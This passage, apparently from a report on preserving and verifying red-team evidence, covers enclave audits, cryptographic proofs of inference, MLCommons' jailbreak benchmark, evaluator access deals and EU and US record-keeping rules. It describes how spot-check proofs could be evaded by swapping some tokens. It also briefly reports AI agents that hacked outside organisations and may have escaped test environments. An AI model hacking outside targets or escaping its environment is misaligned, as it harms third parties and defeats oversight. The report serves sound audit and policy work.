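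In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used enclaves to run safety tests when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer loads encrypted weights, and the auditor loads encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, code and data to the result, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. Customers can later talk to the model in another enclave, where each answer comes with a signed link to the prompt, the model and its audit result. A customer who got a harmful answer could use this link to prove to a regulator that the audited model wrote it.

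The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to four bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor (GPU). Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches their price for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, give a ratio of about 48. They expect GPUs with built-in enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times.

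Trask and colleagues have since used such a GPU, an NVIDIA H100, to test Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before, and Google never saw them in readable form. A 2024 pilot had used only the tiny GPT-2 model and five rows of data. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still judged that the technique needed significant efficiency gains before it would be viable for frontier models. Trask and colleagues give an overhead of under 5 per cent, but that figure comes from an NVIDIA blog post, not their own test. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

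The auditors still had to trust Google a great deal. They couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, because part of it was proprietary. They also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. An enclave's host can also switch it off to end a run it dislikes. A start entry in an outside log would at least show that the run had begun.

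Enclaves also have more general weaknesses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, points out that an attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), two attacks disclosed in 2025 extracted secrets through a device placed between a computer's memory and its socket. Data-centre guards make such an attack harder for strangers, but they offer little protection when the company under audit owns the building. An attacker doesn't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root signing secret from the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP enclaves.

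Few red teamers can use any of this through an ordinary API. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's interface for Gemini does not run requests in an enclave that customers can check, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. Microsoft Azure has one, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

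### Replacing trust in the chip with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a model with fixed weights produced a given output, without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then computes a proof for each output. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes bundling such proofs into attestations of a model's test results, so that others can verify a score without trusting the developer.

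The obstacle has been the amount of computation that cryptographic proofs of inference require. *zkComposer* (2026) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) each measured an older system built by other researchers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a newer system and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic announced in November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

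| System | Model size | Cost of a proof | Source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | About the size of GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens, about 1,560 times as long as generating the response | *zkComposer* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters in this test, 13 billion at most | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens; 41 to 50 times the inference | Solberg |
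| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 71 to 93 times as long as a normal deployment takes to read the same text | Anthropic's figure, cited by Song |

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of a still larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Some other results are partly projections. For example, in *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) measured proofs for complete model layers only up to a width of 128, then estimated the time for GPT-2, whose layers have a width of 768.

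An overhead of 50 or 90 times might be acceptable for a red-team finding, though it would be far too much for a chatbot with millions of users. Solberg estimates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving all 100 March responses would cost at most a few dollars if version 1 were a model of that size. However, Sable would leak the model's weights after about 19,000 proofs, so it is suitable mainly for open models.

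Both Sable and FlashProve prove that an output came from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of one Qwen model picks the same next token as the usual version 86.3 per cent of the time. A single different token early in an answer can turn a refusal into compliance, so the proof is good evidence about a deployed chatbot only if the provider serves the whole-number version to customers. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks one token per proof and doesn't check random sampling. That would make it a poor fit for the March test, which sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. Sable can check every token of a sampled answer against a recorded seed.

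Spot checks take less computation. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a full calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only a path of neurons through the network. Song's system checks random pieces of the calculation the provider ran, so it doesn't need a whole-number version. With the default settings of Song's system, though, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

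Song designed these settings to catch providers that save money with a cheaper model, but a developer that wants to hide a harmful answer might need to change only a few words. Song's system can also bind the hidden system prompt to the proof, but its first version leaves out external safety classifiers, so part of the system under test would remain unverified.

### Auditors who repeat what they read

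An auditor with authentic, complete records can still go wrong by accepting someone else's conclusion. Arslan tested this with a simulated supply chain of six AI agents, which represented one, three or six companies in different versions of the test. Each agent completed one step, such as manufacture or freight, and filed a report. In half of the cases, Arslan introduced a defect at one of the first five steps. Another language model, acting as the auditor, then had to work out where the defect had entered. The agents' work took 345,600 requests to GPT-4.1 mini and the same number to Claude Haiku 4.5.

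With the GPT agents, the auditor found the right step in 63.9 per cent of cases using the original documents, but in only 26.0 per cent using the agents' reports. The reports included the agents' guesses about the origin, and the auditor's answer was one of those guesses 95 per cent of the time. When no agent had guessed correctly, the auditor was right in 4.1 per cent of cases, well below the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five steps at random. With the Claude agents, whose guesses were better, the auditor did about equally well using either source.

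Arslan then deleted the clause that named the suspected step from each report. The auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1 to 45.2 per cent when the GPT agents had all been wrong, but fell from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent when one of them had been right. Accuracy in the all-wrong cases also improved with two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in a simulated software company supply chain, where accuracy no longer fell when one agent had been right.

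Agents' false reports also misled the auditor. In 7,996 cases with no defect and no complaint from any agent, it accused nobody. When an agent wrongly reported a defect, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4 per cent of cases with the GPT agents and 62.6 per cent with the Claude agents.

Both settings were artificial and every auditor was a language model, so the results may not apply to human auditors. The results are still a good reason to store observations and conclusions in separate fields, as Arslan recommends. An AI auditor of the March test could then judge the responses before seeing judge J1's verdicts. If J1 is usually right, hiding its verdicts withholds useful information from the auditor, so it makes sense to measure J1's accuracy on a labelled sample first.

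## Who may see dangerous findings, and on what terms?

An auditor needs the exact input and the full response to check the phishing guide from the March test. A fraudster could use both, because the response is a set of instructions and the input may also work for other harmful requests. Some transcripts contain personal data, such as somebody's home address that an attack got a chatbot to give out. A developer who obtains the inputs can train the next version to refuse them, which ruins them as a test.

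A response can stay dangerous longer than the input that produced it. A jailbreak that no longer works on any system in use is mostly of historical interest, but a usable bomb plan is dangerous whatever happens to the model that wrote it. It helps to store the two separately so that the tester can release one without the other.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons had to settle these questions for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, released in October 2026. The benchmark covers eight models with published weights and 264 harmful requests, or seeds, with 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime and hate. MLCommons sends each seed to a model unaltered, then rewrites it with known jailbreaks and sends it again under the same settings. The same judge scores both sets of responses. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe responses that the model loses under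 attack:

```
Resilience Gap = safe share at baseline − safe share under attack
               = 88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 points
```

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent at baseline to 18.65 per cent under attack. Reporting both rates separates models that are easy to jailbreak from models that comply with harmful requests even without an attack. The gap between the rates is not enough, because a model that gives 30 per cent unsafe answers in both conditions has a gap of zero. MLCommons picked seed prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, so the baseline doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use.

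The average combines very different results for small and large models. The three models with up to 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points. The five larger ones must average roughly zero if every model counts equally. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may have misunderstood the rewritten requests or refused them only because they looked like jailbreaks. Reading the responses would help distinguish these explanations, but only approved reviewers can see them.

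| Material | What the public gets | What authorised reviewers can also see |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A classification of attack types | The specific attacks, their code and which seeds they rewrote |
| Requests and responses | The collection of about 12,000 prompts that the seeds came from | The rewritten prompts, all responses and the human labels |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rubric, rules for violations and measured error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds, and how it combines scores |
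| Results | Each model's grade and Resilience Gap; results by hazard and by attack type for all models together | The evidence behind each model's results for each hazard and attack type |

MLCommons currently withholds each model's results by hazard. For weapons of mass harm, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled figure, partly because results for each model would show attackers which one to use. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future.

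For now MLCommons withholds them for every hazard because it can't attach a proper margin of error. The judge makes more mistakes than MLCommons had aimed for, and 24 seeds per hazard is a small sample. If a model failed on a fifth of 24 unrelated requests, the 95 per cent margin would be about 16 points either way. Rewriting each seed with several attacks narrows the margin only partly, since versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. MLCommons adds that the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so any reported margin would leave out the judge's own uncertainty. That seems too pessimistic, because the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend works with yes-or-no verdicts, provided people have labelled enough responses from each model.

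### What secrecy costs

MLCommons left closed models such as GPT and Claude out of its benchmark, partly to protect its prompts, which the models' providers would have received, and partly because the providers' terms of service may forbid such attacks. The benchmark therefore doesn't cover the products that most people use.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. MLCommons meant to exclude from its test any model that had helped to create the attacks. After the test, it noticed that a Qwen model had written the prompts for one attack, and that a compressed version of the same model was among the eight tested. It disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. But a reader who didn't know which attacks MLCommons had used could not have discovered the problem. MLCommons promises access to authorised auditors and researchers,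 and so far this has included a review of the attack code by one of its own member organisations.

By contrast, another benchmark, JailbreakBench, emphasises reproducibility and requires people who submit results to release their attack prompts, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Good evidence supports this position. Chouldechova and colleagues found the request about dating apps because they could read the list, and Fang and colleagues rebuilt attacks much more successfully with the published code than without it. MLCommons also relies on other people's openness, since it takes all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and submissions. Even so, it couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers.

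Keeping MLCommons' collection secret offers limited protection, because a determined attacker can find the same techniques in the literature. But the attacker won't know which settings worked best when MLCommons tried them on three models, and a ready-made, tested collection would save a less skilled attacker a lot of time.

The stronger argument for secrecy is that developers can train models on open prompts and tune them to score well with an open judge, so scores rise without any real improvement. MLCommons cites research finding that most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. Open prompts therefore seem better for studying how attacks work, and closed ones for comparing products year after year. SORRY-Bench compromises by controlling access to its data and numbering each version, and JBDistill by generating new prompts to replace those that models may have seen.

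### Three layers of release

A tester doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The March findings could go out in three layers:

| Layer | Who can see it | What it contains | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | The claims, snapshot name, dates, number of attempts, verdicts by request number, judge's error rate and status | Whether the ASR follows from the verdicts |
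| Restricted record | Named researchers and the affected developer, under an agreement | The 100 requests, a description of the attack, and responses with the dangerous steps blacked out | Whether the requests are harmful and the model complied |
| Full evidence | Approved auditors in a secure room | The attack script, every input and response in full, and the system prompt | Whether a new judge agrees, and whether the attack still works |

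A secure room may be a physical room or a remote computer. Auditors can read the evidence and run programs on it, but somebody checks whatever they take out. They should be able to bring their own judge; otherwise they can only repeat the tester's scoring. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents an enclave test of Gemini as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. That test is a stricter version of a secure room, because the software also hides each side's material from the other.

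MLCommons chooses the layer by asking whether the information documents a weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit. It also considers how severe the harm could be, whether the attack works on other models and whether anyone can fix the flaw. A jailbreak for an open model may need to stay restricted for longer than one for a hosted chatbot, because nobody can recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. When in doubt, the tester should start with the more restrictive layer, since material can become more public later but not less. The developer is exempt from these restrictions because it needs the working input to fix the flaw.

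Whoever controls the room decides who gets in, so a developer or tester in control could turn away their harshest critics. Publishing the conditions for entry and the number of refusals would make this easier to notice.

### Proving later what a hidden prompt said

Readers of the public summary can't see the attack prompt, so they need assurance that the tester won't replace it before an auditor arrives. Publishing the prompt's SHA-256 hash would make a replacement detectable, but it could also reveal the prompt. Suppose the tester combined one of the 12,000 public prompts in MLCommons' collection with one of 1,000 published jailbreak templates. An ordinary laptop can hash all 12 million combinations in about a minute, and the one whose hash matches is the hidden prompt. A hashed verdict is even easier to recover, because there are only two possibilities to try.

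A salted commitment solves this by adding a long random number, the salt, before hashing:

```
commitment = SHA-256(salt followed by prompt)
```

1. In March, the tester generates a random 32-byte salt, publishes the commitment and keeps the salt and prompt secret.
2. In September, the tester gives both to the auditor.
3. The auditor hashes them together and compares the result with the published value.

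An attacker who guesses the prompt still can't confirm the guess without the salt, and there are 2^256 possible salts. The tester can't switch to another prompt, because the hash would no longer match. Websites that salt passwords usually store the salt next to the hash, but here it has to stay secret until the tester opens the commitment. The tester also has to keep a copy of the salt, because the commitment can't be opened without it.

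Every record needs its own salt. Otherwise, opening request 37 for one auditor would let that auditor test guesses about the other 99. The same problem can arise in a transparency log, because the proof that record 3 is in the log includes the hash of record 4. If record 4 were unsalted, anyone who received that proof could test guesses about its contents.

Salts also help with personal data. Personal details such as a home address shouldn't go in a log that allows no deletions. If the log holds only a salted commitment to the transcript, the tester can delete the transcript and the salt. The remaining entry then reveals practically nothing about the person, but nobody can check that transcript again.

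A commitment doesn't show that the tester sent the text to the chatbot. It also doesn't prevent selective reporting, so the public summary should include the number of commitments and what each one covers.

### What evaluators may publish

Outsiders who test a model before its release often need the developer's permission to publish their findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it does this to protect confidential information and check facts, and that payment never depends on the results.

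The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any snapshot that the public can't yet use. This could seriously hinder comparisons between versions. If a red team breaks a pre-release snapshot and OpenAI fixes the flaw before launch, the flawed snapshot may never be released. The evaluators could then publish their failed attacks on the released model but would need permission to publish their successful attacks on the earlier snapshot. In one of the extracts, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

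In October 2026, Anthropic offered broader terms, giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive, but that evaluators can examine this information and publish their reasoning.

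The first results, three weeks later, showed how much the right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not red teaming. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The company said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster.

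That reason probably applies to fewer red-team transcripts, since a jailbreak seldom reveals how a company trains its models. But it might apply to details of the company's filters, which an auditor needs to explain why an attack stopped working.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redactions don't always matter so much. METR stated that the four companies covered by its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*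 had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI's new programme is more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms. Transluce gets six weeks on OpenAI's premises, with access to a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier tests. OpenAI must approve the staff and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, it accepts no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

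NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. By early December its scope was in dispute. Apollo Research had negotiated four months of work for six people, but according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The disagreement is public, perhaps because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

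Under all these arrangements, a reader who gets only the evaluator's conclusion has to trust the evaluator's judgement, however good the evidence behind it. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that relying on such judgements is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and opaque judgements won't help to develop any. Red teaming is in a somewhat better position, because whether a given input drew a given response is a factual question that a second auditor in the secure room can check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

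Redactions would be easier to trust if evaluators stated in the published report what kind of information each one removed, who asked for its removal and why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. A salted commitment to the removed passage would let readers verify the original text if the developer later agreed to release it.

### Who should keep the evidence?

The developer is the most convenient custodian because it already has the system prompt, the filters and the server logs, and can protect them well. But it would be keeping evidence against itself, and it could train on the test prompts. Evaluators sometimes ask developers not to keep their prompts. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), answers included an offer of "zero data retention" on request where technically feasible, and a promise to ask evaluators before keeping any records. Keeping no records protects the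 test but can destroy the log that an auditor would use to look for hidden runs. As a compromise, the developer could delete the text of the calls but keep a record of how many were made and when.

Evaluators have more reason to preserve awkward findings, but their security may be weaker. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but considers both incidents near misses. An archive of working jailbreaks and weapons instructions from many companies would be a much more attractive target. Evaluators can also run out of money and close.

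A regulator is likely to last longer and may have the power to demand missing files. But keeping all the files there could let a thief steal everything at once, and a company might hesitate to hand over evidence that could lead to a fine. An escrow agent has no stake in the finding, but somebody has to pay it, and any staff who can read the files could leak them.

Encryption removes the need to trust any one of these parties completely. The tester encrypts the evidence, stores copies in several places and splits the key into three shares, any two of which can recover it. In a standard method, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the line might be y = 7 + 3x, and the three holders get the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can work out the line, and therefore the key, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines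 pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

For the March test, the tester, the developer and an escrow agent could each hold a share, and the tester could delete the readable copy. A thief who stole one share would get nothing useful. The tester and the agent could open the evidence over the developer's objections, and if the tester's organisation closed, the developer and the agent could still open it. The agreement has to specify when the agent must cooperate, for example at the request of an approved auditor. Otherwise the developer could block access by persuading the agent to refuse.

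Embedded evaluators need to settle who may see their findings, and on what terms, before they start. Transluce will work on devices that OpenAI provides, and METR's team at Anthropic also uses company equipment. Unless their contracts provide otherwise, most transcripts will probably stay on the developer's computers when the evaluators leave. An encrypted copy placed in escrow before their last day would let a later auditor check the findings without relying on the developer's copy.

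## What do laws and standards require to be recorded and kept?

Laws and official codes settle some questions about who keeps red-team evidence that evaluators' contracts do not, though mostly for the developers of the largest models. The European Union has the most detailed rules. California and New York rely mainly on published summaries, and Illinois will add audits. Older rules for company accounts and medicines set stricter requirements for the records themselves than any of these AI rules.

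### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". That duty has applied since August 2025, but the article doesn't specify what the documentation must contain.

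The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the Act. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance another way.

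The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* treats red teaming as one kind of model evaluation. By the time a signatory releases a model, it normally has to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Five measures matter most for a provenance record:

| Measure | What the developer has to record | When, or for how long |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's versions, how their safeguards differ, and the system prompt | In the Model Report |
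| 7.3 | How each evaluation ran, how the developer scored it and drew out the model's abilities, all relevant results, comparisons across versions and settings, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs | In the Model Report, with more samples if the AI Office asks |
| 7.6 | Updates to the report, with a changelog, version number and date | Before a deliberate change that triggers an update reaches the market; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
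| 9.4 | Information about serious incidents, including the inputs and outputs that led to them | Five years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| 10.1 | A detailed description of the evaluations, their results and the safeguards | At least ten years after the model's release |

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep a description of their evaluations for ten years, but not the transcripts. A developer could arguably satisfy its wording by keeping a thorough methods section and a table of results and deleting the responses, which would leave nobody able to rescore the test.

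By contrast, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible, in much the same sense as the National Academies use the word. A developer can show this, for example, by having an independent party reproduce the result, by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and details of the computing environment, or by using public interfaces and standard tools. A developer who used a public API and a well-known tool could therefore claim to have met the standard without handing over any model responses, even though hosted models can change while keeping the same name.

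The same appendix requires internal validity, meaning that results are accurate for the test conditions. Its examples include large enough samples, reruns with different prompts and safeguards, and keeping test data out of training. The developer also has to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would, and to test any safeguards its safety case depends on against jailbreaks. However, Appendix 3 applies only to full risk assessments. The "lighter-touch" evaluations that developers run between them don't have to meet it, and routine reruns of old attacks could easily fall into that group.

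The developer is not allowed to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects the test from leaking into training, but the developer's ten-year archive may therefore contain no transcripts from the most independent tests. The Code sets no retention period for evaluators, so their contracts should include one.

### What five samples can show

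The samples in the Model Report are meant to help the AI Office interpret the results for itself. Five samples are enough to catch a fault that affects a whole test, such as the wrong prompt in Kozłowski's calls to Claude, if they include the text sent to the model and not just a label for it.

Five samples are much less use against rarer faults. If a fault affects a share f of a large set of responses, the chance that five random ones include at least one example is 1 − (1 − f)^5:

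| Share of responses affected | Chance that five samples include one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of appearing in the sample, a fault has to affect about 45 per cent of the responses.

In the March test, judge J1 marked 20 of 100 responses as successes. A random sample of five responses would include none of the 20 about a third of the time. In the June test, which had eight successes, a sample of five would include none about two-thirds of the time. The AI Office could therefore receive samples from both versions that contain no harmful answers.

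Five random samples are also a poor check on the judge. Suppose 11 of J1's 20 successes were false alarms. The sample would include at least one of them only 45 per cent of the time, and raising that to 95 per cent would take 23 random responses. Drawing all five from the 20 marked successes would raise it to 99 per cent. The Code requires only random samples from the evaluation as a whole, but a developer could easily add five from each kind of verdict.

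Random sampling does little to document an existence proof, because it will probably miss the one transcript that proves the finding. Five random samples from the March test would have a one-in-twenty chance of including the phishing guide. The Code addresses this by requiring developers to include any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a systemic risk, though the developer decides which transcripts qualify.

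The developer also draws the random samples. About one draw in three from the March test would contain no successes, so a dishonest developer could get such a draw by redrawing a few times. The commit-and-sample method would prevent this if the AI Office chose the five samples.

The samples' coverage also depends on what counts as one evaluation. If a developer treats a test of 11 types of harm as a single evaluation, five samples leave at least six types without an example. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, which makes the rule much stronger than a requirement for five samples alone. But the developer can supply them only if it still has the responses. That is a good reason to read the Code as requiring developers to keep all the responses, though no measure says so explicitly.

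### Letting old results count for a new model

Repeating every evaluation for every release would be wasteful, particularly if the new model is just a smaller version of an old one. The Code therefore lets developers skip some work for a "similarly safe or safer model". They compare the new model with a safe reference model, usually an earlier one of their own, and do so separately for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies if:

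- the developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences
- the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher

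If a model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk and doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer has to justify in the Model Report why the model qualifies.

This makes sense for dangerous knowledge, because a model with less knowledge of viruses than its predecessor is unlikely to be more help in making one. It works less well for jailbreaks, because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a model can be no more capable than its predecessor but much easier to jailbreak. Only the third condition covers this, but it refers to *known* differences, and a developer that hasn't rerun its old attacks will know of fewer. Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that old red-team results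 may also be a poor guide to a new base model, even if the capability scores match. A paired rerun of the regression set would provide evidence for the third condition with little effort, but the Code doesn't specifically require one.

The reference model may have few records, because any model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. The developer must still know enough about it and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

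If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete all the work it skipped on the later model. Suppose version 2 of the chatbot relied on version 1, and a new attack showed that version 1 had never been acceptably safe. The developer would have to find every model that depended on version 1. Like the search for findings that relied on judge J1, this works only if somebody recorded the links when the developer made the claims.

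### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market. But it describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

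The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires them to document adversarial testing.

In the first big case, the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports the investigation and says it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter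 #115*).

The Code's incident rules call for a root cause analysis that includes the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. Its preamble warns that this information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices an incident. Its argument that record-keeping therefore has to start beforehand also applies to red teaming.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, which suggests that enforcement had not gone that far. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. This request seems right, because a reproducible record is of little use to a regulator that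 has no staff to reproduce the results.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a developer with annual revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an old one, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. The developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial, so a changed system prompt might never trigger a new report.

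The law's retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts from a published document. A developer may redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover transcripts that were never in the document. If a developer publishes a two-page summary of 10,000 attacks, this rule requires it to keep any text it redacted from the summary, but not the transcripts of the attacks.

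Developers have an indirect reason to keep more records. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Test logs would make it easier for a developer to defend a claim that its model resisted attacks.

New York came closer to requiring a provenance record. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized", so the duty to make tests repeatable,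 the American provision that would have helped auditors most, probably did not survive.

Illinois has gone further on audits with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect in January 2027. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks compliance with the act and assesses the company's internal controls. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

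The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Neither the auditor nor the company may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. If the company's framework promises a red-team test before each release, the auditor would have grounds to ask for the transcripts to check that the test took place. The company might reply that a summary is enough, and the word "reasonably" in the access requirement allows that argument.

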